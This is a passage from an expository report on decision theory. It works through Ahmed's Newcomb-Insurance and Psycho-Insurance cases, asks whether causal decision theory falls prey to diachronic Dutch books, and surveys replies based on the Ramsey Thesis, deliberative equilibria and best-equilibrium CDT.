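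The other oddity is that the transparent box is empty, so the myopic chooser has no reason to prefer one choice of boxes to the other. A critic might say that CDT does not recommend either choice at stage 1. If the transparent box instead contains k dollars, with k somewhere between 0 and 50, two-boxing is worth 100q + k to her and one-boxing 100q, so she takes both boxes, as two-boxers do in the original problem. She then bets "accurate" and collects 25 + k dollars for certain. If she had taken one box and bet "inaccurate", she would have had $75 for certain, which is 50 − k dollars more.

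The other dominance relation becomes stronger, because taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate" now beats taking one box and betting "accurate" by 50 + k dollars instead of 50. A sophisticated chooser will still take one box if she is confident enough that the predictor expected it, but q must now exceed 0.5 + k/200. With $20 in the transparent box, for instance, if q is above 0.6, she carries out a plan that pays $70 less than another in either state. If q is below 0.6, she takes both boxes and finishes with $45 when she could have had $75.

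At k = 50 the two insured plans pay the same, and with more than $50 in the transparent box, taking both boxes and betting "accurate" is no longer dominated. This limit depends on the size of the bets. In general, the plan is dominated only if k is less than b − a. With Newcomb's original $1,000 and $1,000,000, a bet on "accurate" that wins $1,000 or loses $3,000 meets this condition, and the threshold for r is still 0.75. Taking both boxes and betting "accurate" would then pay $998,000 if the predictor expected one-boxing and $2,000 if not. Taking one box and betting "inaccurate" would pay $999,000 or $3,000, respectively.

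### A coin the predictor cannot foresee

Schwarz describes one change to the case that does rescue the sophisticated chooser. The transparent box is again empty, but the agent has a third option at stage 1. She can toss a fair coin to decide whether she takes one box or both. The predictor can foresee that she will toss the coin but not how it will land.

After a toss, the prediction has only a 50% chance of matching what she did, so she should bet "inaccurate", which is worth 0.5 × 75 − 0.5 × 25, or $25. Adding her expected winnings from the opaque box gives

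U(toss, then "inaccurate") = 100q + 25

U(one box, then "accurate") = 200q − 75

U(both boxes, then "accurate") = 25

Tossing has the highest value for every q strictly between 0 and 1. The plan it leads to has an expected payoff of $125 if the predictor expected one-boxing and $25 if the predictor expected two-boxing. No other plan does better in both states.

Schwarz's conclusion is less comfortable for CDT, because he assumes a predictor who can be wrong only about the coin. An agent who is sure that she will one-box then has a q of exactly 1, and one-boxing and tossing tie at $125. On the version of CDT that he favours, she should take one box and bet "accurate". The tie disappears if the predictor is right only 95% of the time about agents who choose for themselves. An agent who is sure that she will one-box then values one-boxing at $115 and tossing at $120, so she tosses the coin.

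The coin doesn't help a myopic chooser. She considers only the boxes at stage 1, and if the transparent box contains even a dollar, she prefers taking both boxes to tossing. Ahmed could also make the coin useless to a sophisticated chooser by supposing that the predictor foresees how coins land. But since an unpredictable coin would help her, his objection to sophisticated CDT depends on the agent having no way to make her choice unpredictable.

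### A forgone gain

In Newcomb-Insurance, an agent who takes both boxes and bets "accurate" is certain to gain $25, although she could have been certain of gaining $75. If she takes one box and bets "accurate", she may lose $75, but with a 95% reliable predictor the chance of that is only 5%, and her expected gain is $115. Neither plan brings a sure loss, so the case is not a diachronic Dutch book.

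That may not matter much. Suppose everyone has to take part and the organisers deduct $50 from each person. Since the deduction is the same whatever the agent does, it gives her no reason to change her boxes or her bet. But taking both boxes and betting "accurate" now leaves her $25 down in every state, while taking one box and betting "inaccurate" would have left her $25 up. The deduction has turned a forgone gain into a sure loss, just as the bookmaker's $5 present turned Mira's sure loss into a small profit. Anyone who thinks the sure loss shows that the agent is irrational should probably be worried by the forgone gain too. The way she comes to lose is still different, because the $50 is a charge she cannot avoid and not a bad bargain she was talked into. If she could stay out, a sophisticated chooser who expected to take both boxes would do so.

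The forgone $50 is also harder to explain away than one-boxers' greater wealth in the original problem, where the two-boxer can say that she never had a chance at the million. In Newcomb-Insurance she probably never had a chance at the $100 either, but she could still have had $75 by leaving an empty transparent box on the table and betting that the predictor had got her wrong.

### What EDT recommends

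EDT values the four plans as follows:

V(one box, "accurate") = 125r − 75(1 − r) = 200r − 75

V(one box, "inaccurate") = 75

V(both boxes, "accurate") = 25

V(both boxes, "inaccurate") = 175(1 − r) − 25r = 175 − 200r

With r at 95% these come to $115, $75, $25 and −$15, so the best plan is to take one box and bet "accurate". This holds whenever r is above 0.75, the same threshold as for the bet alone. An evidential agent who takes the stages one at a time reaches the same plan. At stage 1, considering only the boxes, she values one-boxing at 100r and two-boxing at 100(1 − r), so she takes one box if the predictor is better than chance. At stage 2 she bets "accurate". If she looks ahead to the bet at stage 1, she compares 200r − 75 with 25 and again takes one box. At 95% reliability, she would take both boxes only if the transparent box held more than $90.

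Her plan is also dominated, because taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate" would have left her with $50 more, whatever the predictor expected. This is not a defect under EDT, because on Ahmed's view dominance is no reason to prefer a plan when acts are evidence about the states, as they are here. The dominating plan would pay her $175 if the predictor expected one-boxing, but an agent who follows that plan should expect to lose $25.

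A sophisticated follower of CDT who is confident that she will one-box carries out the same plan as the evidential agent and can expect the same $115, so the objection to her must be that she does something she condemns in others, not that she earns less. As Weirich reports, Ahmed takes the two-boxer in the original problem to rely on the principle that an option is irrational if the agent knows that some identifiable alternative would have made her better off. Ahmed holds that anyone who accepts this principle for single choices must also accept it for sequences of choices, but causal theorists can reject this step. If the step is sound, the follower of CDT must judge the plan that her own theory led her to carry out to be irrational. The evidential agent can carry out the same plan without inconsistency because she never accepted the principle.

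## Psycho-Insurance: how a certain loss arises

An agent who follows CDT can be certain to lose money in Psycho-Insurance, whereas in Newcomb-Insurance she forgoes $50 but is never certain to lose money. Ahmed based Psycho-Insurance on the psychopath button, which the philosopher Andy Egan published in 2007 as a counterexample to CDT. In Egan's case, the agent can press a button that kills every psychopath. She would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but not if she has to die for it. She is confident that she isn't a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it would not turn her into a psychopath.

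*CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* assigns pressing a value of 10 if she is not a psychopath and −90 if she is, and assigns doing nothing a value of 0. If c is her credence that she is a psychopath, CDT values pressing at 10(1 − c) − 90c, or 10 − 100c. At c = 0.05 this is 5, so on CDT it seems she should press. EDT uses her credence that she is a psychopath given that she presses, which is close to 1, and so values pressing at nearly −90. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) defends CDT but grants that its apparent advice seems absurd, since pressing will almost certainly kill her.

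A causal theorist may deny that CDT gives this advice, because an agent who is about to press can hardly remain confident that she isn't a psychopath. Ahmed tries to block this reply by adding a second button. It also kills all psychopaths, but it charges a small fee, and pressing it is no evidence that the agent is a psychopath. CDT recommends pressing this button over doing nothing. If she must press one of the two buttons, CDT recommends the free one, because they have the same effect. So if the free button is better than the other, and the other is better than doing nothing, the free button should be better than doing nothing, and that is the choice Egan described. *CDT for reflective agents* answers that her credence that she is a psychopath can differ between these choices, because it depends on what she expects to do and therefore on what options she has. Weirich similarly suggests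 that new options can change her grounds for preferring one act to another.

Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, had argued that Egan's examples add nothing new to whatever case exists against CDT. Egan's button example also relies on the reader's sense that pressing is absurd. In Psycho-Insurance, Ahmed replaces the deaths with small sums of money and adds a bet, which produces a loss that anyone can check.

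### A dollar on the button

A predictor has already predicted whether the agent will press a button. Pressing it costs her $1 if he predicted that she would and wins her $1 if he predicted that she wouldn't. If she doesn't press it, she neither gains nor loses money. After she has chosen, but before she learns what he predicted, she may bet that he was right. The bet wins her $0.50 if he was right and loses her $1.50 if he was wrong. Unlike in Newcomb-Insurance, she can decline to bet.

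| Plan | Prediction: she presses | Prediction: she does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, then decline the bet | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Don't press, then decline the bet | $0 | $0 |

An agent who presses the button and bets loses 50 cents in both states, and she would have lost nothing if she had done neither. This sure loss arises without an entry fee. Betting without pressing is also a dominated plan, because pressing without betting pays 50 cents more in each state. But betting without pressing doesn't guarantee a loss, since it makes a profit if the predictor was right.

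The sure loss comes from taking opposite bets on the same fact, as Mira did with her two tickets. Pressing is a bet at even odds that the predictor did not expect it, so its break-even probability is 50%. Once she has pressed, betting that he was right means betting that he did expect it. She risks $1.50 to win $0.50 on this second bet, so its break-even probability is 75%. Nobody could think at any one moment that both bets were worth taking, because that would require being more than 50% confident that he didn't expect her to press and more than 75% confident that he did.

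### Who presses

The accuracy bet has the same odds as the one in Newcomb-Insurance, so she accepts it if r is above 0.75, whether or not she has pressed. With a 95% reliable predictor, it is worth 40 cents to her.

At stage 1, let p be her credence that the predictor expected her to press, and suppose that p does not change while she makes up her mind. (Some causal theorists reject this supposition, because her credence should follow her leanings.) A myopic follower of CDT looks only at the button:

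U(press) = −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p

U(don't press) = 0

She presses if p is below one half. A sophisticated follower of CDT foresees that she will take the bet in any case, and includes it:

U(press, then bet) = −0.50

U(don't press, then bet) = −1.50p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.50 − 2p

She presses if p is *above* one half.

| | p = 0.3 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic: value of pressing | +$0.40 | −$0.40 |
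| Myopic: value of not pressing | $0 | $0 |
| Sophisticated: value of pressing | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Sophisticated: value of not pressing | −$0.10 | −$0.90 |

The myopic agent therefore presses when p is 0.3, and the sophisticated agent presses when p is 0.7. Both then take the bet and lose 50 cents for certain.

The myopic agent presses because she thinks she will probably win the dollar. The sophisticated agent presses even though she thinks she will probably lose it, because she knows she is about to bet that the predictor is right. Since she believes he expected her to press, pressing is her best chance of making him right. If she didn't press, she would still take the bet, and at her present credences she would expect to lose 90 cents on it. So she knowingly accepts the loss of 50 cents. Mira was in the same position when the bookmaker sold Tuesday's ticket to everyone, because refusing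 the first offer did not protect her from the second.

When p is below one half, either kind of agent does not press the button and then bets. This explains a difference between Weirich's and Schwarz's accounts of Ahmed's objection. In Weirich's account, a follower of CDT foresees the bet and does not press. Ahmed objects that this plan is dominated, because pressing without betting would have paid more whatever the prediction was. In Schwarz's account, her p is above one half, so she presses and is certain to lose 50 cents. A sophisticated agent incurs this sure loss only when p is above one half.

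A bookmaker could also exploit the agents who don't press the button, by attaching the risk to not pressing. Suppose pressing is free, while not pressing costs $1 if the predictor expected it and wins $1 if he didn't. A myopic agent with p at 0.7 now doesn't press, expecting to gain 40 cents, then takes the bet and loses 50 cents for certain. A sophisticated agent with p at 0.3 does the same. An agent whose p is exactly one half is indifferent, but a one-cent reward for not pressing would make her choose it, and she would still lose 49 cents. This assumes that an agent's p stays the same when the payoffs change, which a causal theorist might dispute.

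Philosophers use the labels "myopic" and "sophisticated" in different ways. Neal describes Ahmed's myopic agent as one who picks the best of the four plans and then takes its first step. With p fixed, CDT values the plans, in the order of the first table, at −0.50, 1 − 2p, 0.50 − 2p and 0. The best plan is to press and decline the bet if p is below one half, and to do neither if it is above. This agent therefore presses in the same cases as one who considers only the button. If she presses, she then abandons her plan because she finds that she wants the bet. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) retells the case with a decision about smoking in place of the button, and applies "sophisticated" to an agent who treats the whole problem as a single choice among four alternatives. Such an agent would plan not to bet, and would avoid the sure loss if she could hold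 herself to the plan.

### Weaker predictors

With Ahmed's stakes, the predictor has to be right more than 75% of the time, but with other stakes it can be much less reliable. The derivation below extends his case and is original to this report.

Keep the stake on the button at $1, but let the accuracy bet win 1 − d dollars or lose 1 + d, where d is between 0 and 1. Ahmed's bet has d = 0.50. An agent who presses and bets now ends up with

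−1 + (1 − d) = −d if the predictor expected her to press, and

1 − (1 + d) = −d if he did not.

Her sure loss is d. The value of the bet at stage 2 is

r(1 − d) − (1 − r)(1 + d) = 2r − 1 − d,

so she accepts it if d is below 2r − 1. The size of d has no influence on whether she presses. The myopic agent ignores the bet at stage 1, and the sophisticated agent compares −d with 1 − d − 2p, so that d cancels and she again presses if p is above one half.

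| Reliability (r) | Upper limit on the sure loss, per dollar staked on the button |
|---|---|
| 95% | $0.90 |
| 75% | $0.50 |
| 60% | $0.20 |
| 51% | $0.02 |
| 50% | none |

The bookmaker has to stay just below the limit, because at the limit itself she is indifferent to the bet.

The limit is easier to understand from the agent's position just after she has pressed. She then holds a gamble that loses $1 with probability r and wins $1 with probability 1 − r, so she expects to lose 2r − 1 dollars. She would pay anything less than that to cancel the gamble. Apart from its price, d, the accuracy bet wins $1 if the gamble loses and loses $1 if the gamble wins, so it cancels the gamble exactly.

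The limit also measures how strongly her act is correlated with the prediction. Her credence that the predictor expected her to press is r given that she presses and 1 − r given that she doesn't, and the difference between these is 2r − 1. If r is one half, her act is no evidence about the prediction, and she will not pay anything to cancel a fair gamble. Any reliability above one half gives the bookmaker some room. (A predictor who was usually wrong would serve him equally well if he reversed the payoffs of the button and let her bet against the predictor's accuracy.)

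Suppose a predictor is right 60% of the time. Ahmed's original bet would be worth −30 cents to the agent, so she would decline it. The bookmaker therefore sets d at 0.10, so that she wins 90 cents if the prediction was right and loses $1.10 if it was wrong. Suppose also that she is myopic and thinks it 25% likely that she will press. Her credence p that the predictor expected her to press is then 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 0.45. Pressing is worth 10 cents to her, so she presses. Then p rises to 0.6, and she expects to lose 20 cents on the button. The bet is now worth 0.6 × 0.90 − 0.4 × 1.10, or 10 cents, so she takes it and is certain to lose 10 cents overall. With $1,000 on the button and the bet scaled to match, she would lose $100.

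The blog post *Dutch-Booking CDT*, since superseded by a later version, sketches the more general claim that a bookmaker can exploit followers of CDT when their causal expectations differ from their conditional ones, but it does not work out rigorously which decision problems allow this. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) construct another diachronic Dutch book in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*.

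### Why the same agent takes both bets

The predictor's reliability, r, affects the myopic agent's value for pressing, 1 − 2p, only by limiting the values that p can take. If the predictor is 95% reliable, p has to be between 0.05 and 0.95. Within that range, her value for pressing depends on what she expects to do, so she may think pressing is a good bet even though she knows that people who press nearly always lose their dollar. As soon as she has pressed, her credence that the predictor expected her to press goes from p to r. If p was 0.3, the gamble she thought was worth 40 cents is worth −90 cents to her at stage 2.

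Causal theorists leave r out of the first calculation on purpose. Neal notes that David Lewis insisted in 1981 that CDT must use unconditional credences. Lewis's version of CDT is the one Ahmed's book criticises.

Unlike Mira, the agent at the button has new evidence when she changes her credence, namely that she has pressed, and it is reasonable for her to respond to it. People who respond sensibly to evidence sometimes lose money. An investor who buys shares for $100 and sells them for $60 after a bad profit report has lost $40, though both trades may have been reasonable. But the profit report could have been good, whereas pressing the button can only bring bad news. The agent can work out beforehand that her credence in the unfavourable prediction will be 0.95 if she presses and 0.05 if she doesn't. Her credence of 0.3 before choosing is an average of these, weighted by how likely she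 thinks she is to press. CDT uses this average to value pressing, although she knows she will reject it once she has pressed.

Ahmed blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering, from which evidence that any observer could see is irrelevant or invisible. Before the agent chooses, an onlooker might share her credence of 0.3, but he would say that she should expect to lose 90 cents *if she pressed*. She agrees with him a moment later, once she has acted.

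Neither credence causes the loss by itself. Suppose an agent refused to treat her act as evidence about the prediction, even after acting. With p at 0.3, she would press, then think the predictor only 30% likely to have been right, and decline the bet. With p at 0.7, she would not press, again think him 30% likely to have been right, and decline. She would avoid both the sure loss and the dominated plans, but only by disregarding the predictor's record of being right 95% of the time, and few causal theorists would want to defend that.

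The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey held the more limited view that an agent who is still deliberating cannot treat the acts she is considering as evidence about her past. Ahmed introduces Psycho-Insurance while arguing against this view. Weirich points out that CDT does not depend on Ramsey's view. A causal theorist can admit that pressing would be evidence about the prediction and still say that such evidence is no reason for or against pressing. This makes the agent's position stranger in one respect, because she can tell that pressing would be bad news but must ignore this when deciding.

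### What the bookmaker needs to know

Losing money to someone who knows more does not show that an agent is irrational. A bookmaker who had read the prediction could sell a losing bet to almost anyone. A Dutch book is supposed to show irrationality, so Rabinowicz (2014) describes an agent whom a clever bookmaker can exploit even if he knows no more than she does. Rabinowicz credits the general idea to Ramsey, who wrote of a "cunning bettor".

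The bookmaker in Psycho-Insurance meets this condition. He can fix the stakes of the button and the bet in advance, and he doesn't need to see the prediction, because an agent who presses and bets pays him 50 cents whatever the prediction was. To foresee that she will press, he has to know p, r and whether she looks ahead, all of which she knows herself.

The agent would lose 50 cents even if the predictor had made his prediction by tossing a coin. She takes the bet because she *believes* he is reliable, and the loss is the same in both states. A bookmaker who knew about the coin when she didn't would earn no more from her if she pressed and bet.

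He has to run both the button and the bet to be sure of a profit. If two people ran them separately, an agent who pressed would lose 90 cents on average to the owner of the button and win 40 cents on average from the owner of the bet. She would still be 50 cents down, but neither owner would be sure of a profit.

He also takes a risk by offering the bet to everyone, because agents who leave the button alone will accept it too, and with r at 95% each of them costs him 40 cents on average. If he offered the bet only to people who had pressed, he could not lose money to anyone who took it. The myopic agent would still press, bet and pay him 50 cents. The sophisticated agent would not press, because leaving the button alone would now keep her out of the bet, and she would prefer nothing to a certain loss of 50 cents. Mira declined for the same reason when the bookmaker sold Tuesday's ticket only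 to Monday's customers. So he can exploit a sophisticated agent only if he offers her the bet whatever she does at stage 1.

### The evidential agent's bet

EDT uses r at both stages. It values the four plans as follows:

V(press, bet) = −0.50

V(press, no bet) = −r + (1 − r) = 1 − 2r

V(no press, bet) = 0.50r − 1.50(1 − r) = 2r − 1.50

V(no press, no bet) = 0

With r at 95% these come to −$0.50, −$0.90, $0.40 and $0, so the best plan is not to press the button and then to bet. The evidential agent reaches the same plan if she takes the stages one at a time. Pressing is worth −$0.90 to her and not pressing is worth $0, so she doesn't press. The bet is then worth $0.40, so she takes it. If she looks ahead to the bet, pressing is worth −$0.50 and not pressing is worth $0.40, so again she doesn't press. None of these calculations depends on how likely she thinks she is to press. If r is between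 50% and 75%, she neither presses nor bets.

She is not guaranteed a profit. If the predictor was wrong, which has a 5% probability, she loses $1.50, three times what an agent who presses and bets loses. Pressing and declining the bet also dominates her plan, but as in Newcomb-Insurance, she would expect to lose money by doing that.

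## What the agent believes while deciding

Whether a follower of CDT is certain to lose money in Psycho-Insurance depends on p, her credence, when choosing, that the predictor expected her to press. A myopic agent presses if p is 0.3, and a sophisticated one presses if p is 0.7. Those calculations assume that p stays fixed while she deliberates. If she could not rationally still have such a credence when she acts, the bookmaker might be unable to guarantee that she loses money.

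### The Ramsey Thesis

The Ramsey Thesis is Ahmed's name for the view that a deliberating agent cannot treat the acts she is considering as evidence about the past. In symbols,

Cr(K | A) = Cr(K)

for every past state K and every act A that she is considering. The idea goes back to Ramsey, in *General Propositions and Causality*, a paper of 1929 that distinguishes the past as what we can know about without knowing our present intentions.

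If the thesis is true, EDT and CDT give every act in these problems the same value, because their formulas differ only in that EDT uses Cr(K | A) where CDT uses Cr(K). An evidential theorist who accepts the thesis should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She should also value pressing the button at 1 − 2p, as a causal theorist does, however accurate the predictor has been.

In *A dutch book against CDT? (EDC, ch.8)*, Schwarz sets out the best argument that Ahmed finds for the thesis. According to this argument, while an agent is deliberating, asking what she will do is the same as asking what she should do, so any fact relevant to one question is relevant to the other. For example, a gambling addict may know that she has often given in to temptation, but that is no reason to gamble tonight. If her record is irrelevant to what she should do, it must also be irrelevant, while she deliberates,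 to what she will do.

Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention, and that only the intention should be unaffected by the addict's record. Schwarz isn't sure about this, but he doubts that asking what an agent will do is equivalent to asking what she should do. An agent who has just begun to deliberate can have a well-founded expectation about what she will do and no opinion yet about what she should do. Even at the end, if she doubts her own rationality, she may expect to do one thing while thinking that she ought to do another. He adds that the addict example is irrelevant. The relevant question for decision theory is whether pressing is more likely on the hypothesis that the predictor foresaw it. It clearly is, and accepting this gives the agent no reason to press.

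Psycho-Insurance provides a more direct argument against the thesis. Suppose an agent obeys the thesis while deliberating but treats her acts as evidence once she has performed them. With p at 0.3, she presses, becomes 95% confident that the predictor expected her to press, takes the bet and loses 50 cents. This happens whether she follows EDT or CDT, since the two agree for an agent who obeys the thesis.

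The change in her beliefs is also hard to defend. Before she pressed, her credence that the predictor expected her to press, *given that she pressed*, was 0.3. Since then she has learned only that she pressed, yet her credence is now 0.95. This violates conditionalisation, the rule that when an agent learns something, she should adopt the credences she previously had on the supposition that it was true. Her fault is therefore similar to that of Mira, who changed her credence about the weather without learning anything.

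A causal theorist who rejects the Ramsey Thesis does not have this fault. Her credence in the prediction given that she presses is 0.95 from the beginning, but CDT doesn't use that credence to value the act. Ahmed's complaint about the agent's special perspective applies both to the Ramsey Thesis, which hides the evidence from the agent, and to CDT, which treats it as irrelevant to her choice. Either can lead to the same loss, but only the agent who accepts the thesis has also updated her beliefs badly. The objection to CDT therefore has to show that ignoring the evidence is a mistake even for an agent whose beliefs are rational.

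### Whether she can predict her own act

Some philosophers go further than the Ramsey Thesis and deny that a deliberating agent has any credence about which act she will choose. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Liu and Price's *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019) explains why the view holds if credences are dispositions to bet. Suppose someone offers the agent $10 if she presses, in order to measure how likely she thinks she is to press. The offer makes pressing $10 more attractive, so her response may show how much she wants $10, but not how likely she thought she was to press.

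This would create more trouble for CDT than for EDT. EDT needs only the reliability r, which is a credence about the prediction given each act, and Ramsey thought that a person could have a conditional credence of this kind without any definite credence in the condition. CDT needs p. With a 95% reliable predictor,

p = 0.05 + 0.9b,

where b is her credence that she will press. An agent whose p is 0.7 must therefore be about 72% confident of pressing. If she can have no credence about her own act, she can have no p either, and CDT has no weights to put in its formula.

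The causal theorist James Joyce argues that a deliberating agent does have such credences. On his account, her confidence that she will decide to press rises or falls as pressing comes to look better or worse than the alternative, and by the time she is certain, she has usually decided. Her beliefs about her decision are self-fulfilling, so each one creates evidence for itself. He concludes that she may ignore any other evidence about what she is likely to do, a principle he calls the evidential autonomy thesis. Liu and Price think Joyce's disagreement with Levi is largely verbal, because Ramsey would have called Joyce's "belief" about one's decision an intention.

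This does not settle p. If 72% of people like her press the button, an onlooker might remain 72% confident that she will, but she need not. This freedom covers only the choice she is making now. She cannot make herself believe that she will refuse the bet at stage 2, because that is a later decision, which she has to predict as she would predict someone else's.

### Credence that follows intention

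Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and Joyce all let an agent's credence about the state change with what she is inclined to do. She leans towards an act, revises her credence in the state, and compares the acts again. She stops at a deliberative equilibrium, where, decided or undecided, she has no reason to change, given her beliefs at that point.

An equilibrium need not be a decision. In Egan's original case, deciding to press makes the agent think she is a psychopath, so pressing looks terrible, but deciding to do nothing makes pressing look attractive again. The two acts look equally good when her credence that she is a psychopath is 0.1, so *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* concludes that she should be 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press.

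Ahmed objects that an agent in this state seems to have given up her agency, since her indifference between pressing and doing nothing seems to give her no reason to be so confident that she will do nothing. Schwarz compares her to a donkey between two equally good stacks of hay, which can resolve to eat from one and be confident that it will, while still liking both equally. The comparison only partly answers the objection, because resolving to do nothing makes pressing look better, and the donkey's resolution has no such effect on the other stack. Schwarz also allows that indecision may involve reduced agency. The agent would then control how inclined she is towards each act, but some process below the level of her reasons would select the act. Arntzenius seems to regard indecision as only the agent's uncertainty about what she will do.

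### Three equilibria in each case

In the insurance cases, the bet at stage 2 creates equilibria that the button alone would not have. Suppose the predictor is almost perfect, so that p is practically equal to b. Without the bet, pressing is worth 1 − 2b and not pressing is worth 0. The agent prefers to press when b is below one half and not to press when it is above, so she can settle only at b = one half. If she expects to take the bet whatever she does, pressing is worth −0.50 and not pressing is worth 0.50 − 2b. She then prefers to press when b is above one half and not to press when it is below, so each act becomes more attractive relative to the other as she grows more confident of performing it.

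Schwarz finds three equilibria at stage 1 of each case. The table gives the expected payoff at each equilibrium and what the agent thinks she would get by departing from it, assuming that she would still bet that the predictor was right.

| Case and state of mind | Expected payoff | Expected payoff if she departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb-Insurance: settled on one box | $125 | $25 |
| Newcomb-Insurance: settled on both boxes | $25 | −$75 |
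| Newcomb-Insurance: evenly undecided | $75 | $25 with either choice |
| Psycho-Insurance: settled on pressing | −$0.50 | −$1.50 |
| Psycho-Insurance: settled on not pressing | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Psycho-Insurance: evenly undecided | $0 | −$0.50 with either choice |

An agent who has settled on pressing may dislike her position, but she sees no way to improve it, since not pressing would make the prediction false and lose her the bet. Neal (2026) describes the same reinforcement in Newcomb-Insurance, where a tentative decision to take both boxes makes the agent more confident that the predictor expected it, which strengthens her decision.

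The payoffs for indecision are harder to interpret. In Psycho-Insurance, an undecided agent thinks that pressing and not pressing would each cost her 50 cents on average, yet she expects to break even. She values each act with p at one half, as CDT requires, but her expectation from indecision takes into account that the predictor will probably have foreseen whichever act she performs. She will then lose 50 cents if she presses and win 50 cents if she doesn't, which averages to zero.

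### Whether the predictor foresees how indecision ends

That calculation assumes a predictor who can foresee the final act of someone who never makes up her mind. A less capable predictor might foresee only that she will be undecided, and then have to guess. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* works through both possibilities for Newcomb-Insurance, and Schwarz does the same for Psycho-Insurance. The averages for an evenly undecided agent are the same in both cases, but what she does at stage 2 differs.

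If the predictor foresaw her act, she bets that he was right. In Newcomb-Insurance, she receives $125 if she takes one box and $25 if she takes both, or $75 on average. If he had to guess, he is as likely to be wrong as right, so in Newcomb-Insurance she bets "inaccurate". Her four possible payoffs are then $75, $75, $175 and −$25, which again average $75. In Psycho-Insurance she declines the bet. She then has an even chance of winning or losing a dollar if she presses, and gets nothing if she doesn't, so the average is still zero.

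If the predictor foresees the act, she may therefore press without ever having decided to, take the bet and be certain to lose 50 cents. She will not take the bet if the predictor has to guess, so indecision cannot lead her to the certain loss in that case. Schwarz thinks Ahmed's description of the case arguably implies a predictor who foresees the act.

The predictor's powers also affect whether deliberation moves the agent towards even indecision or away from it. Suppose she leans slightly towards pressing and p is 0.6. If she expects to bet, pressing is worth −50 cents and not pressing −70 cents, so she leans further towards pressing. If she expects to decline the bet because the predictor could only guess, pressing is worth −20 cents and not pressing is worth nothing, so she leans back towards the middle. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* suggests that assumptions about deliberation like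 Skyrms's might support the undecided state in Newcomb-Insurance. This seems plausible when the predictor has to guess, but when he foresees the act, a small inclination in either direction is enough to move her away from the middle.

Joyce's 2018 chapter in *Newcomb's Problem*, a collection edited by Ahmed, gives a fuller account of how indecision might end. Gallow's review of the collection, *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, explains this account with an example based on one of Ahmed's. An agent must drink from one of two vials. A predictor who is 60% reliable has poisoned the vial he expected her to choose. For a tiny fee, she can let a coin choose for her, and he cannot foresee how it will land. The coin gives her a 50% chance of survival, whereas choosing a vial herself seems to give her only 40%. Joyce nevertheless defends CDT's verdict that she should not pay. Joyce thinks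 she should deliberate until she is evenly undecided between the vials, when each seems 50% likely to be safe and, unlike the coin, neither costs anything. Then she should *pick* one, by a process that does not respond to reasons, and not reconsider.

Gallow points out that the agent's pick is still 60% likely to be the poisoned vial. According to Joyce, if the agent had to choose now between the coin and picking for herself later, she should pay for the coin under CDT, because the correlation between a future pick and the poison would be relevant to her choice. Gallow finds it hard to see why the correlation should matter when the pick is part of a later decision but not when it is the last step of the present one.

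Joyce's account also affects the myopic agent at the button. If her credence follows her intention, her pressing no longer depends on p happening to be 0.3. She ends up evenly undecided, with p at one half, and has to pick. Pressing and not pressing then both seem to be worth nothing, but if the predictor foresees picks with 95% reliability, she will lose 90 cents on average when she picks pressing. She will then take the bet, which makes her loss a certain 50 cents. Letting credence follow intention therefore doesn't protect the myopic agent, because she is still certain to lose when she picks pressing, which is about half the time.

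### Choosing between equilibria

A sophisticated agent has three equilibria to choose from, and causal theorists disagree about which she may accept. Permissive CDT allows any of them. Best-equilibrium CDT, which Schwarz favours, allows only the one with the highest expected payoff. It generalises the rule that would have Nadia decline the policy when buyers are riskier. Some theorists might instead allow only the equilibria that an agent could reach by deliberating in the right way.

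Best-equilibrium CDT recommends not pressing and then taking the bet, with an expected gain of 50 cents, or 40 cents if the predictor is only 95% reliable. She might lose money if he was wrong, but she never faces a certain loss. In Newcomb-Insurance, it recommends taking one box and betting "accurate" for $125, although that plan is dominated. Best-equilibrium CDT therefore avoids the Dutch book but is still open to the other objection.

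A defender of the Dutch book may ask what happens if p is 0.7. Schwarz replies by distinguishing the agent's credence when she starts to deliberate from her credence when she has finished. She can start with p at 0.7, perhaps because she knows that most people press. As she becomes convinced that not pressing is right, she also becomes convinced that she won't press and that the predictor foresaw this, so p falls almost to zero. According to best-equilibrium CDT, she should never *finish* deliberating with p at 0.7, so the bookmaker gets no certain profit from her.

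Permissive CDT doesn't offer the same protection, because it lets her settle on pressing. Neither does a theory that has her move step by step towards whichever act currently looks better. When p is 0.7, pressing is worth −50 cents and not pressing −90 cents, so she leans further towards pressing, which raises p and widens the gap until she presses. Schwarz's agent has to settle on not pressing, even though it is 40 cents worse by her present causal calculation. The ranking of equilibria therefore protects her. If her credence merely followed her intention, she could still incur the loss.

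### Whether the ranking is evidential

The agent ranks the equilibria by how much she can expect given that she settles on each act. With a 95% reliable predictor, that is −50 cents for pressing and 40 cents for not pressing. An EDT agent who looks ahead to the bet gets the same figures. In Newcomb-Insurance, an agent who follows best-equilibrium CDT prefers $115 to $25, as an EDT agent does.

Best-equilibrium CDT still differs from EDT because it ranks only states that have already passed a causal test. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing fails the test, since an agent settled on one-boxing can see that taking both boxes would give her another $1,000. Two-boxing is the only equilibrium, so EDT's expected value of $950,000 for one-boxing is never considered. Without the causal test, the two theories would no longer differ. Weirich suggests that CDT might keep its measure of an option's value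 but base *choice* on the option's expected utility given that the agent carries it out. If that rule ranked one-boxing and two-boxing without first applying the test, it would compare $950,000 with $51,000 and recommend one-boxing.

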